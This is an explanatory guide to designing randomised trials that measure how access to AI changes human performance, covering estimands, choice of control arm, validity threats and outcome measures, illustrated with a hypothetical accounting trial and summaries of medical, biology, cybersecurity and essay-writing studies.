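# How to Design and Run Randomised Trials of AI Uplift on Human Performance

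## What a human uplift trial measures and what it assumes

A human uplift trial is a randomised trial that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers recruit participants, randomly choose who gets the AI system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Each group of participants under the same condition is called an arm, and the control arm is the comparison group, which lacks the AI access being tested. The AI system nearly always runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such trials have covered programming, legal work, customer service, medicine and biology. Some test whether AI makes ordinary work better or faster. Others test whether it would help someone do harm, and AI companies and governments use those results when deciding how a model may be released.

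The word "uplift" suggests a gain, but the change may be zero or negative, so *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer. Organisations also use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the British government's AI safety institute associates the word with help for people who want to do harm, while OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no human performance involved.

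Most tests of AI do not involve users. In a benchmark, researchers score a model on a fixed set of questions. Red-teaming involves people, who try to get harmful output from a model, but it often lacks a proper comparison group, so it cannot establish how much better off a user is with the model than with a search engine.

People using a model can perform much worse than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants in three arms each consulted a language model, while those in the control arm used whatever they would use at home, mostly web search. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers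 gave them the scenarios directly, but people consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. The trial found no significant difference between the arms on what the patient should do.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their solo score of 94.9%. This was partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of it. Many users then failed to pick the right suggestion from those the models offered. Neither exam questions on the same conditions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The three models date from 2024, so 34.5% is not an estimate for current systems. The trial was still worth running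 because nobody could have worked out that figure from the models' solo score. *ChatBench* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between a model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

### One person, two possible results

In a hypothetical trial, trainee accountants look for planted errors in a set of accounts. All of them have web access, and half, chosen at random, also get an AI assistant. The success rate is 30% without AI and 50% with it.

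Each trainee has two possible results: the one she would get with the assistant and the one she would get without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes and write them, for trainee *i*, as Y_i(1) and Y_i(0), where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The effect of AI on her is the difference:

τ_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

The effect of an AI assistant on one person's success at a task, such as doing a set of accounts, equals 1 if the assistant turns her failure into success, −1 if it turns her success into failure, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can observe this effect, because she does the accounts either with the assistant or without it. Letting her do them twice does not solve the problem, since she has had practice by the second time. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats one person at two moments as two separate experimental units, each missing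 one of its two possible results.

What a trial can estimate is the average of these effects over all *n* trainees, which equals the difference between two averages:

τ = (1/n) Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)] = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

AI access raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, but this average effect doesn't show how many trainees the assistant helped or harmed. Of every 100 trainees, it might help 20 who would otherwise have failed and harm none. It could also help 35 and mislead 15 who would have found the errors on their own. Both cases produce the same two success rates.

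Trainees should be assigned to AI by chance because accountants who choose their own tools are likely to take up AI if they already benefit from it, and this can bias the comparison. The same textbook illustrates the problem with a simulation of 500 patients and a treatment that makes them worse by about half a point on average. When a doctor who knows how each patient will respond treats only those who will benefit, the treated patients do better than the untreated ones by 2.17 points. Assigning the treatment by coin toss instead gives a difference of −0.55, close to the true average effect. Accountants would predict their own benefit less perfectly than this doctor does, but their choices could bias the comparison in the same way.

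*Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* (Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2023) describes randomisation as the solution to a missing-data problem. Each trainee has two possible results, one with AI and one without, and researchers can observe only one of them. Random assignment ensures that which result is missing doesn't depend on how able or motivated the trainee is. The AI arm's average then estimates how the whole group would perform with AI, the control arm's average estimates how it would perform without, and the difference between them estimates the average effect of AI. A before-and-after comparison within the AI arm would not isolate this effect, because people also improve with practice.

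Random assignment makes the arms comparable on average, but in a small trial one arm may well end up with more of the experienced trainees. *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (Senn, 2011) lists as a myth the claim that valid inference requires balance on such factors. The margin of error around the result already allows for chance imbalances. Harrer and colleagues advise against the common practice of testing for baseline differences between the arms to check whether randomisation "worked".

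### Two assumptions that AI strains

Writing Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) as two definite numbers relies on implicit assumptions. The statistician Donald Rubin spelled them out in 1980, and together they are called the "stable unit treatment value assumption".

One assumption is that the treatment is a single, well-defined thing. The effect of "the AI assistant" is ambiguous if the assistant changes during the trial. A drug tablet is the same in week eight as in week one, but a commercial AI system can change because its provider can alter the model, safety filters or tools without telling anybody. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the public models would run code and install software when the team began planning a study, but that the same model later refused far more often and the team could no longer access the earlier version. In the accounting trial, suppose that half of the AI arm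 works before an update and succeeds 60% of the time, and the other half works after it and succeeds 40% of the time. The arm's overall success rate would be 50%, which is not the rate for either version.

"Without AI" is also hard to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control arm with web access may be receiving some of the treatment.

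The other assumption is that one person's assignment does not affect another person's result. In the accounting trial, a trainee with the assistant might tell a colleague in the control arm that the trouble is in the supplier ledger. His chance of success then depends on her assignment as well as his own, so there is no longer one fixed number for his result without AI. If such tips raise the control arm's success rate from 30% to 35%, the trial reports an effect of 15 percentage points when the true effect is 20. This indirect exposure is called spillover, while contamination occurs when a control participant uses a chatbot in breach of the protocol. Researchers cannot detect either one from the success rates alone.

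### Four kinds of validity

A randomised trial can go wrong in largely unrelated ways. The usual scheme, which the psychologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell set out in 2002, separates four kinds of validity.

Construct validity is how closely the things researchers vary and score match what they mean to study. Suppose a trial is meant to test whether AI helps trainees check accounts, but every planted error is a duplicated invoice. The assistant is good at matching lines, so the success rate jumps. The trial has shown that AI helps trainees find duplicated invoices, but it offers no evidence about other errors an employer cares about, such as an inflated valuation or a sale booked in the wrong year.

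Internal validity asks whether AI access caused the difference between the arms. People who drop out can spoil it even after perfect randomisation. Say that 100 trainees start in the control arm, of whom 30 would succeed, and that 20 of the strugglers give up and go home. Now 30 of the remaining 80 succeed, or 37.5%, and the apparent effect falls from 20 points to 12.5. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses much the same example but gets the direction wrong, listing it as a fault that inflates the effect. A control arm that has lost its weakest members makes AI look less useful.)

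External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues concerned British members of the public, imagined illnesses and three particular models, and it is good evidence about that combination. It gives a reason to run further trials with nurses, people who are actually in pain or a model released this year, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate for them.

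Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data support the claimed effect, its size and its certainty. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which clinical officers at 16 facilities in Kenya worked with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control arm. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio (the odds of failure in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm) was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. That interval is compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% rise, so the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. The adjusted estimate favours AI, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher in the AI arm. Because failure was so rare, AI could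 have lowered the failure rate by at most about two percentage points.

Based on a trial run with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should not aim for this kind of inference. It considers statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists) and formal hypothesis tests senseless here, and recommends a rich description of how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one answer. Such description is useful, because the transcripts in the medical trial explain far more than its success rates do. But the transcripts could not have shown that people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine. That required a control arm and enough participants to rule out chance. Several AI companies have also promised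 to act when evaluations cross set risk thresholds, which seems close to a go/no-go decision.

### What practitioners find hard

The fullest account of how these trials go in practice is *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, an interview study by Paskov and colleagues, done mostly at the research organisation RAND. RAND published it in March 2026 in a working paper series that does not guarantee formal peer review, and the team revised it in May. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, all of whom had run or were running at least one uplift study. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials with an AI arm and a control arm. Six dealt with biology or biological risk. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so a review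 of published papers would probably miss them.

The team identified nine challenges from the transcripts and rated how much each stems from language models. "Intensified" challenges are familiar problems that standard remedies still largely handle. "Transformed" challenges are familiar problems for which those remedies are no longer enough, and "native" challenges have little or no precedent in earlier trials.

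| Phase | Challenge | Validity at risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Tasks cover only some of the routes to the real-world outcome | Construct | Intensified |
| Design | Defining a control arm when everyday tools contain AI | Construct | Transformed |
| Recruitment | Finding the people whom the question is about | External | Intensified |
| Recruitment | AI proficiency (skill in using AI and judging its output) differs and changes | Internal, external | Transformed |
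| Execution | Intervention fidelity: keeping the AI system as the protocol specified it | Construct, internal | Native |
| Execution | Contamination and spillover | Internal | Transformed |
| Execution | Expectancy effects: beliefs about AI alter performance | Internal, external | Transformed |
| Documentation | Reporting under commercial and security secrecy | External | Intensified |
| Documentation | Carrying results over to other models and later dates | External | Intensified |

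Several of these conflict. A trial in a real office over several months resembles real use, but colleagues may talk to each other and the provider may change the model during that time. A trial held in a closed room over one afternoon avoids both problems, but it may differ greatly from how people work.

The team acknowledges that the ratings are its own judgement, and the single "native" rating is open to dispute. Since 2020, medical journals have had reporting rules under which researchers testing AI tools should state the algorithm's version and the policy on updates. The new difficulty seems to be that researchers often cannot find out whether an update has happened.

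Sixteen interviewees is a small sample, even for a small field. Fourteen worked at American institutions, thirteen were at universities or independent research institutes, and only one came from an AI company, although the companies run many of the studies that matter most for release decisions. The interviews are also more than a year old. The table omits statistical conclusion validity because the interviewees raised problems with how an effect is defined and how widely it applies, not with how it is estimated. That omission fairly reflects the interviews, but it is not evidence that sample sizes are adequate. With the median of 110 participants split evenly, the accounting trial would detect its rise from 30% to 50% slightly less than 60% of the time, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

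## Fixing the question and choosing the control arm

So far the accounting trial has compared trainees "with AI" and trainees "without AI". Two teams could interpret those phrases differently and get very different results, even if both ran careful trials. Researchers therefore begin by writing down the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate: which effect, of what, on whom, compared with what.

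*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for reporting results that works just as well for planning. It covers the people, the task, the AI access researchers assigned, the human outcome, the comparison, the study period and the limits on where the result applies. To fill it in before recruiting anyone, researchers have to make several decisions.

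### Writing the estimand

Being offered AI and using it can have different effects. Suppose that 80 of every 100 trainees in the AI arm open the assistant and 20 ignore it. The difference between the arms as assigned, or intention-to-treat effect, is still 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points. If nobody in the control arm uses AI, and an unopened assistant makes no difference to anyone, the whole gain comes from the 80 who opened it:

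0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

The 25-point figure is the complier effect, the average effect of AI on people who use it if and only if they are assigned to it. A firm deciding whether to buy licences needs the 20-point intention-to-treat effect, because some of its staff will ignore the software too. The complier effect is more relevant to a trial about misuse, since someone planning harm is unlikely to ignore the tool. The *Principles* recommend the intention-to-treat effect as the main analysis and the complier effect as a check. This is safer because the complier effect also depends on the two assumptions above.

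A trial's conclusion can depend on which participants the analysis includes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the web, and half had the web plus chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Among everyone who started, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded in the cell culture task, against 55.3% of the control arm, a difference that was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025), though dropout may have biased this comparison. Hong and colleagues reported both analyses, but a team that chose between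 them after seeing the results could have picked the conclusion it preferred.

"The AI system" may mean a bare model or a finished product with its filters, tools and interface. The models in the biology trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the result reflects how the models could help a novice rather than what the public would get from the ordinary products. Participants could also switch between companies and received new models as they came out. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to the leading chatbots of summer 2025 as a group, and the effect can't be attributed to any one of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people with several models may do better because they can check one against another, which is a problem if a developer wants to assess a single model.

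The *Principles* recommend giving both arms the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for the control arm, so that the benefits of a better layout aren't attributed to the AI. This makes sense for a trial of the model, but a firm buying the product also pays for the layout and may want to know the effect of the whole product.

The estimand also has to specify how skilled the users are with AI. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users can do a task with AI now and how well they would do it after a few years of practice with a released model. A release decision depends heavily on how well practised users would do, but a trial with ordinary volunteers measures how well users do today. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before randomisation, but still warn against treating their result as a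 worst-case estimate, partly because novices will get better at getting help from AI and partly because newer systems come with specialised tools.

An average effect can miss what happens among the most capable people. The effect on them can mean either the difference between the best results in each arm or the gain among people who were already the strongest before the trial. Suppose trainees look for 20 planted errors, and the best tenth find at least 18 in the AI arm and at least 14 in the control arm. That gap of four is useful if the worry is how good the best results become, whoever produces them. It doesn't show that the strongest trainees would each find four more errors with AI, because different sorts of people may reach the top tenth with AI and without it. To estimate the effect on the strongest trainees, researchers must identify them with a test before randomisation and then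 compare the arms within that group, which will be small.

Finally, a trial may aim to show that uplift exists or that it stays below some limit. A superiority trial shows that uplift exists if the whole confidence interval lies above zero. A trial shows that uplift stays below a limit Δ if the whole interval lies below Δ. With 100 trainees in each arm, the accounting trial's 20-point effect has a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 33 points. This is good evidence of uplift, but it does not show that the effect is under 30 points.

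In Hong and colleagues' superiority trial, four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no evidence of uplift on this outcome, and the interval excludes a tripling of the completion rate but not a doubling. To judge whether that is reassuring, somebody has to set a limit on acceptable uplift, preferably in advance.

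Whether a design is cautious also depends on which of the two aims a team has. A team that wants to show that AI helps is being cautious if it leaves the filters on, recruits people with ordinary AI skills and gives the control arm good tools. The same choices would bias the trial towards a comforting answer if the team wanted to show that AI gives little help to criminals.

For the accounting trial as described so far, the estimand could read:

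> The trial measures the difference between two groups of second-year trainee accountants in the proportion who find every planted error in one set of accounts within three hours. One group is offered assistant X (one fixed version, with its commercial filters and spreadsheet tools) after an hour's training. The other is offered the web with generative AI blocked. Everyone in the first group is counted, whether or not they open the assistant.

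The plan would add that the team will claim uplift only if the 95% confidence interval lies above zero. In symbols, with *c* standing for the control condition and E for the average over all such trainees:

τ(c) = E[Y_i(AI)] − E[Y_i(c)]

Y_i(c) replaces the earlier Y_i(0), because a trainee's result without AI depends on what she has instead.

### What the control arm may use

In their interviews, Paskov and colleagues found control arms that ranged from basic web search to other software and human experts. The table lists six options. Its last column uses the internet-only control (web access but no generative AI) as the reference point and assumes that participants in the AI arm can also use the web.

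| Control participants may use | What the comparison measures | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | What AI and the web add together | Larger |
| The web without generative AI | What generative AI adds to the web | Reference point |
| The web with AI summaries in search results | What a dedicated assistant adds to today's search engines | Smaller |
| Their usual tools and methods | What changes if these people adopt the system | Smaller if they already use AI |
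| An older or openly available model | What the new system adds to AI that people can already get | Smaller, possibly negative |
| Advice from a human expert | Whether AI can stand in for an adviser | Smaller, often negative |

A control arm with no tools suits tasks that people normally do from memory, such as a closed-book examination. It is the easiest control to supervise and changes little from year to year. For most other work, the measured effect of AI would include help that a search engine or textbook would have given. Denying the AI arm web access too would not solve this, because the result would still include the benefit of having something to consult.

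An internet-only control arm is right when the question is about generative AI in general, including whether chatbots help people do more harm than they could with a search engine. Hong and colleagues gave their control arm search engines, online textbooks, YouTube and read-only access to forums, but blocked chatbots, AI summaries and messaging. Such a control arm requires equipment and supervision.

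The AI arm in the biology trial also had web access. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Without web access, the AI arm would probably have done worse, and the trial would have measured the effect of replacing the web with chatbots instead of adding chatbots to it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, but on computer-based tests. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completed laboratory work. Both control arms excluded AI, so a difference in what "without AI" meant is unlikely to explain why the results differ. Differences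 in the tasks, participants or models could explain it.

Leaving AI summaries in the search results is right when researchers want to measure what a chatbot adds for someone with an ordinary browser today. But they then can't keep the control arm constant, because the search company decides which queries get a summary and what it contains. They would at least need to record what participants saw.

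Usual practice is the natural control for an employer or a health service deciding whether to adopt a system, and the medical trial by Bean and colleagues used it. Participants will use different methods, so researchers must record what they did, and the result applies only to that mix of methods. There was no single "normal" way to work even before AI. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

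An AI company about to release a model may want to know how much more it helps people than the models already available. The right control for that question is an older model or one that anybody can download. Performance usually differs less between people using two different AI systems than between people with and without AI, so the trial needs more participants. Researchers must also give the control model an equally good interface and instructions, or the trial will overstate the new model's benefit. Researchers can reuse a downloadable model in later trials because its provider can't withdraw it.

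A human expert is the right comparison when the realistic alternative to AI is to ask a colleague or hire a consultant. This control arm is expensive, and because experts vary, the result of a trial with two advisers depends partly on who those advisers are.

*LLM Novice Uplift* includes a comparison between novices who have AI and experts who do the task themselves. The experts are not a control arm, because nobody can randomly assign a novice to be an expert. Their score is a baseline, a reference point for judging the size of uplift or comparing it across trials and over time. Other baselines include the AI system working alone and the control arm of an earlier trial. If qualified auditors find every planted error 65% of the time, the assistant has closed 20 points of the 35-point gap between trainees and auditors. This comparison helps readers judge the size of the uplift, but it can't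 establish what caused the remaining gap, since auditors differ from trainees in far more than training.

### One AI arm, three uplift figures

Suppose the accounting trial had three control arms. Trainees with no tools succeed 20% of the time, and those with the web but no AI succeed 30%. In the usual-practice arm, 60% of trainees already use an assistant about as good as the one being tested. Those trainees succeed 50% of the time and the rest succeed 30%, so the arm's overall success rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%.

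| Control arm | Success in control arm | Success in AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.50 |
| Web without AI | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.67 |
| Usual practice | 42% | 50% | 8 points | 1.19 |

A press release could truthfully announce that AI raises the success rate by 150% or by 19%. The AI arm is the same in every row, so the uplift figures differ only because the control arms do:

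τ(c₁) − τ(c₂) = E[Y_i(c₂)] − E[Y_i(c₁)]

For the internet-only and usual-practice arms, this gives 20 − 8 = 42 − 30 = 12 points.

Ranking AI systems by uplift can therefore give the wrong order when their trials used different control arms. Suppose another team tests a better assistant against usual practice and finds that 60% of similar trainees succeed with it, an uplift of 18 points. The weaker assistant, tested against no tools, has an uplift of 30 points. A reader who sees only the uplift figures will pick the weaker assistant, which is a good reason to publish the success rate in every arm.

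### The dispute over the internet-only control

Supporters of the internet-only control value it because it isolates the effect of generative AI and keeps that effect comparable from year to year. The objection is that fewer and fewer people are limited to the internet without AI. Few trainees will work for long without AI, and a criminal who is refused one company's new model won't go back to a search engine if he can download another company's. An internet-only control therefore overstates what withholding that one model would achieve.

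A usual-practice control arm avoids this objection, but usual practice changes as AI spreads. Suppose the accounting trial is repeated three years later, when 90% of trainees use an assistant at work and succeed 68% of the time. The other 10% still succeed 30% of the time, so the usual-practice arm's success rate is about 64%. Trainees given the newest assistant succeed 70% of the time. Uplift over usual practice has fallen from 8 percentage points to 6, while uplift over the web without AI has doubled from 20 points to 40.

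One expert in the Paskov interviews called this a "boiling frog" problem, because the reference point rises gradually and hides a large change in what people can do. Comparing each new model with its predecessor has the same weakness. Five releases that each add 8 percentage points would look modest individually but together would raise a 30% success rate to 70%.

The internet-only control can also change over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic's use of "2023 level online resources" as one way to define it. Researchers can block chatbots and search summaries, but ordinary web pages increasingly contain AI-written text. If that text is useful, the control arm performs better and measured uplift shrinks. People who rely on chatbots may also be worse at searching without them, which would lower the control arm's performance and make uplift look larger. A frozen collection of documents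 would solve the first problem but not the second, and it would be even further from how people work.

Specifying the decision a trial will inform resolves much of the disagreement over the control arm. Usual practice is the better control for a firm buying software, and the models already available are the better control for a company judging what one more release would change. Neither control measures how much AI as a whole has changed what an untrained person can do. That overall change matters most for dangerous tasks, so the case for keeping an internet-only arm is strongest there, however artificial it becomes. The success rate in the AI arm deserves as much attention as the uplift, since it does not depend on the choice of control arm.

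Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested describing the tool or way of working that AI replaces, and agreeing on standard control arms and baselines for common settings such as academic research. If someone repeated a standard internet-only arm every year or so, other teams could use a realistic control and still compare their results with the internet-only baseline. That comparison would be rougher than one within a single trial because the participants would differ.

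### Trials with three or more arms

A team with enough participants can run several control arms. If the accounting trial has an internet-only arm, a usual-practice arm and an AI arm, it yields both the 20-point and the 8-point figures. The 12-point difference between the two control arms is an estimate of how much the trainees' existing use of AI contributes.

Adding a third arm makes the estimates less precise. With 200 trainees in two arms, the margin of error on the 20-point effect is about 13 points either way. With the same 200 split across three arms, it is about 16. The team should also name its main comparison in advance, because three arms allow three comparisons and so three chances to find something striking.

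Researchers can also vary how much AI each arm gets. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, randomly assigned 24 American university students to write a short essay with no AI, limited AI or unlimited AI, eight to each arm. Students in the limited arm could send a chatbot at most three prompts and got answers of no more than 100 words. Two consultants from the university's writing centre graded the essays, and the average scores were almost identical: 88.7% with no AI, 88.4% with limited AI and 89.4% with unlimited AI. Average writing time rose with access, from 22.5 minutes to 27.8 and then 30.4.

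The arms seemed to differ more in how students felt about their essays. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. Christenson and colleagues suggest that limiting AI may preserve a sense of authorship while keeping some of its benefits. But a gap of at least three students would turn up in roughly three of every ten such trials even if the two kinds of access had the same effect. The similar essay scores are also weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, a study of this size could detect only very large differences in quality.

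The two arms differed in the number of prompts allowed, the length of the answers and the kind of help on offer, so the trial could not separate their effects, even with a larger sample. The limited chatbot had instructions to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas, while the unlimited one did not. The cap on prompts may have mattered least, since students with unlimited access sent only 4.5 prompts on average, compared with 2.5 in the limited arm. The chatbot also had no memory of earlier messages, which confused students who sent follow-up questions and probably did more harm in the unlimited arm, where students could send more of them.

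To learn what the cap does, researchers would change only the cap. If they also care about the instructions, they can use a factorial design, which combines every version of one feature with every version of the other. The four AI arms would have capped or uncapped prompts, each with or without the instruction to give only general guidance, and a fifth arm would have no AI. All participants in the four AI arms contribute to the estimates of both the cap's effect and the instruction's effect.

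Graded access is most useful when somebody could impose the limit in practice. If trainee accountants succeed 47% of the time with ten questions a day and 50% with no limit, a firm could buy a cheaper subscription with that limit and lose little. A developer hoping to hold back misuse with a daily cap would learn from the same figures that a cap of ten questions barely does so.

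## Choosing tasks and scoring performance

The accounting trial uses one set of accounts, and a trainee succeeds only if she finds every planted error. The measured effect of AI might be quite different with other accounts or a lower pass mark.

### Covering the routes to a goal

People can usually reach a goal by several routes, but a trial can test only a few. A trainee might catch a false invoice by checking it against deliveries, by phoning the supplier or by noticing that a cost has jumped since last year. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to narrow down the routes in order to study misuse at all, but that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

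AI can also change which route people take. Suppose that without AI, people succeed 10% of the time by route A and 2% by route B, and that AI raises B to 30% but doesn't change A. A trial of only route A would find no effect, even though people who are free to choose would switch to B and succeed 20 percentage points more often. A positive result can also mislead. If a third route already works 40% of the time without AI, the improvement in route B matters little to anyone who knows about the third.

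Researchers can ask people who know the field to list the ways to carry out the real activity and identify where most attempts fail. Help with a step that nearly everyone manages anyway won't raise the overall success rate much. An expert in the Paskov interviews also suggested that, before launch, researchers ask the study's designers and the people who will use its results how well the task represents the real activity. Recording the answers makes it harder for people to dismiss the task as unrealistic later because they dislike the result.

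AI can't improve performance by supplying help that the task already gives every participant. Hong and colleagues gave participants in their biology trial a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and included irrelevant items in the list of available supplies. In one test from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by contrast, novices received the published paper behind a virology problem. The study acknowledges that this made the test closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature, and probably reduced the uplift that the test could show.

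### Realism in cybersecurity trials

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises researchers who treat success in hacking exercises as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad the consequences would be. An exercise shows something that could go wrong but gives only partial evidence of how often it would happen, because practical constraints may keep real attackers from using the same skill.

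*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks against practice systems. Half had access to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and half had no AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either arm finished the harder chains.

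Among novices, uplift was largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave them basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. Alternatively, too few novices may have got far enough for a later effect to show.

RAND later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an Anthropic AI agent that can run commands and work through many steps by itself. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The trial's finding of little uplift therefore applied to people using 2025 chatbots and was a poor guide to what agents could do by April 2026.

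Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these exercises. That is plausible, since their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, but they did not test this claim on novices. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that the public can do much worse with a model than the model does alone.

The exercises also lack an opponent. Nobody monitors the practice systems, which have known weaknesses, whereas a company's security staff may notice an intruder and shut him out. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. Such tests cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill and on whether the defenders also had AI.

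### Floor and ceiling effects

A task that nearly everyone fails reveals little about AI, and so does one that nearly everyone passes. These are called floor and ceiling effects. Suppose that AI doubles the odds of success on three sets of accounts, and that the trial has 100 trainees in each arm:

| Accounts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
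| Very hard | 2% | 4% | 2 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Moderate | 30% | 46% | 16 points | About 2 in 3 |
| Very easy | 95% | 97% | 2 points | About 1 in 8 |

Scores on the harder attack chains were at or near the minimum. With today's agents, the AI arm could instead score at or near the maximum. A trial would then show a very large gain over people without AI, but researchers could not use it to measure differences between good agents.

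The best precaution is a pilot with people like the eventual participants, some with AI and some without. Varying the tasks' difficulty also helps, because at least some are likely to fall in the useful range. One expert in the Paskov interviews suggested letting AI agents try the tasks first. This can reveal loopholes and badly specified tasks with little effort, but it won't show how hard people will find the tasks.

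Some teams screen participants instead. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help in fixing security flaws, excludes from its analysis any developer who fails both training exercises. Screening reduces floor effects, but it removes people who can't manage the basics. In the RAND trial, uplift was largest among novices at the first steps, so a similar screen might have hidden most of it.

### Comparing outcome measures

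| Measure | Example in the accounting trial | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Finds all 20 errors | Easy to understand | Treats 19 errors the same as none |
| Graded quality | A mark for the written report | Separates good work from adequate work | Depends on the graders |
| Time | Minutes until the last error | Employers pay for time | People who fail have no finishing time |
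| Attempts | Number of submissions before success | Useful if each attempt costs money or risks detection | Cautious people make fewer attempts |
| Milestones | Finds the first ten errors | Gives information when few people finish | Reaching one may not lead to success |
| Partial credit | Points for each error found | Uses more of the data | Depends on the points for each error |

Changing the weights in a partial-credit score can reverse a result. Suppose trainees with AI find, on average, four more minor errors than the control arm but one fewer major error. The AI arm leads by three points if every error is worth one point, but trails by one if major errors are worth five. The team should therefore fix the weights before seeing any data and state which measure is the main one.

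Success or failure is usually the best main measure if the outcome matters only when someone finishes, as with an attack. Milestones and partial credit then help explain the result, and they matter more if the task turns out to be too hard.

### Why time is difficult to interpret

In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only people who finish is also risky because AI can change who finishes.

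In the accounting trial, suppose that 30 of every 100 trainees would succeed even without AI, and that they take 100 minutes without it and 80 minutes with it. AI also enables another 20 to succeed, but they need 160 minutes. The average time among successful trainees is then 100 minutes without AI and 112 minutes with it, so AI appears to slow people down even though nobody did worse.

The remedy is to include everyone in the average and record the full three hours for those who fail. The average is then 156 minutes without AI and 146 minutes with it, a saving of 10 minutes. Statisticians call this average the restricted mean survival time because they first used such methods to study how long patients live.

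Agents cause a different problem, because people can do other work while an agent runs. Say a trainee uses an agent to prepare a set of accounts. She spends 10 minutes giving it instructions, answers clients' emails for 40 minutes while it works and spends 10 minutes checking the result. Doing the accounts herself would have taken 50 minutes. With the agent, the job took 20% longer, but she spent 60% less time on it. The first figure matters to a client who is waiting, and the second to a firm that pays her by the hour.

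Even the second figure assumes that she answered the emails as well as usual. If she runs three agents on three sets of accounts for 90 minutes, a time sheet that records the whole period against each set will show 270 minutes of work. One solution is to give both arms the same mix of tasks for half a day and count everything they finish to an acceptable standard. Researchers can also forbid other work during the task, which makes time easier to measure but removes one of the main benefits of an agent.

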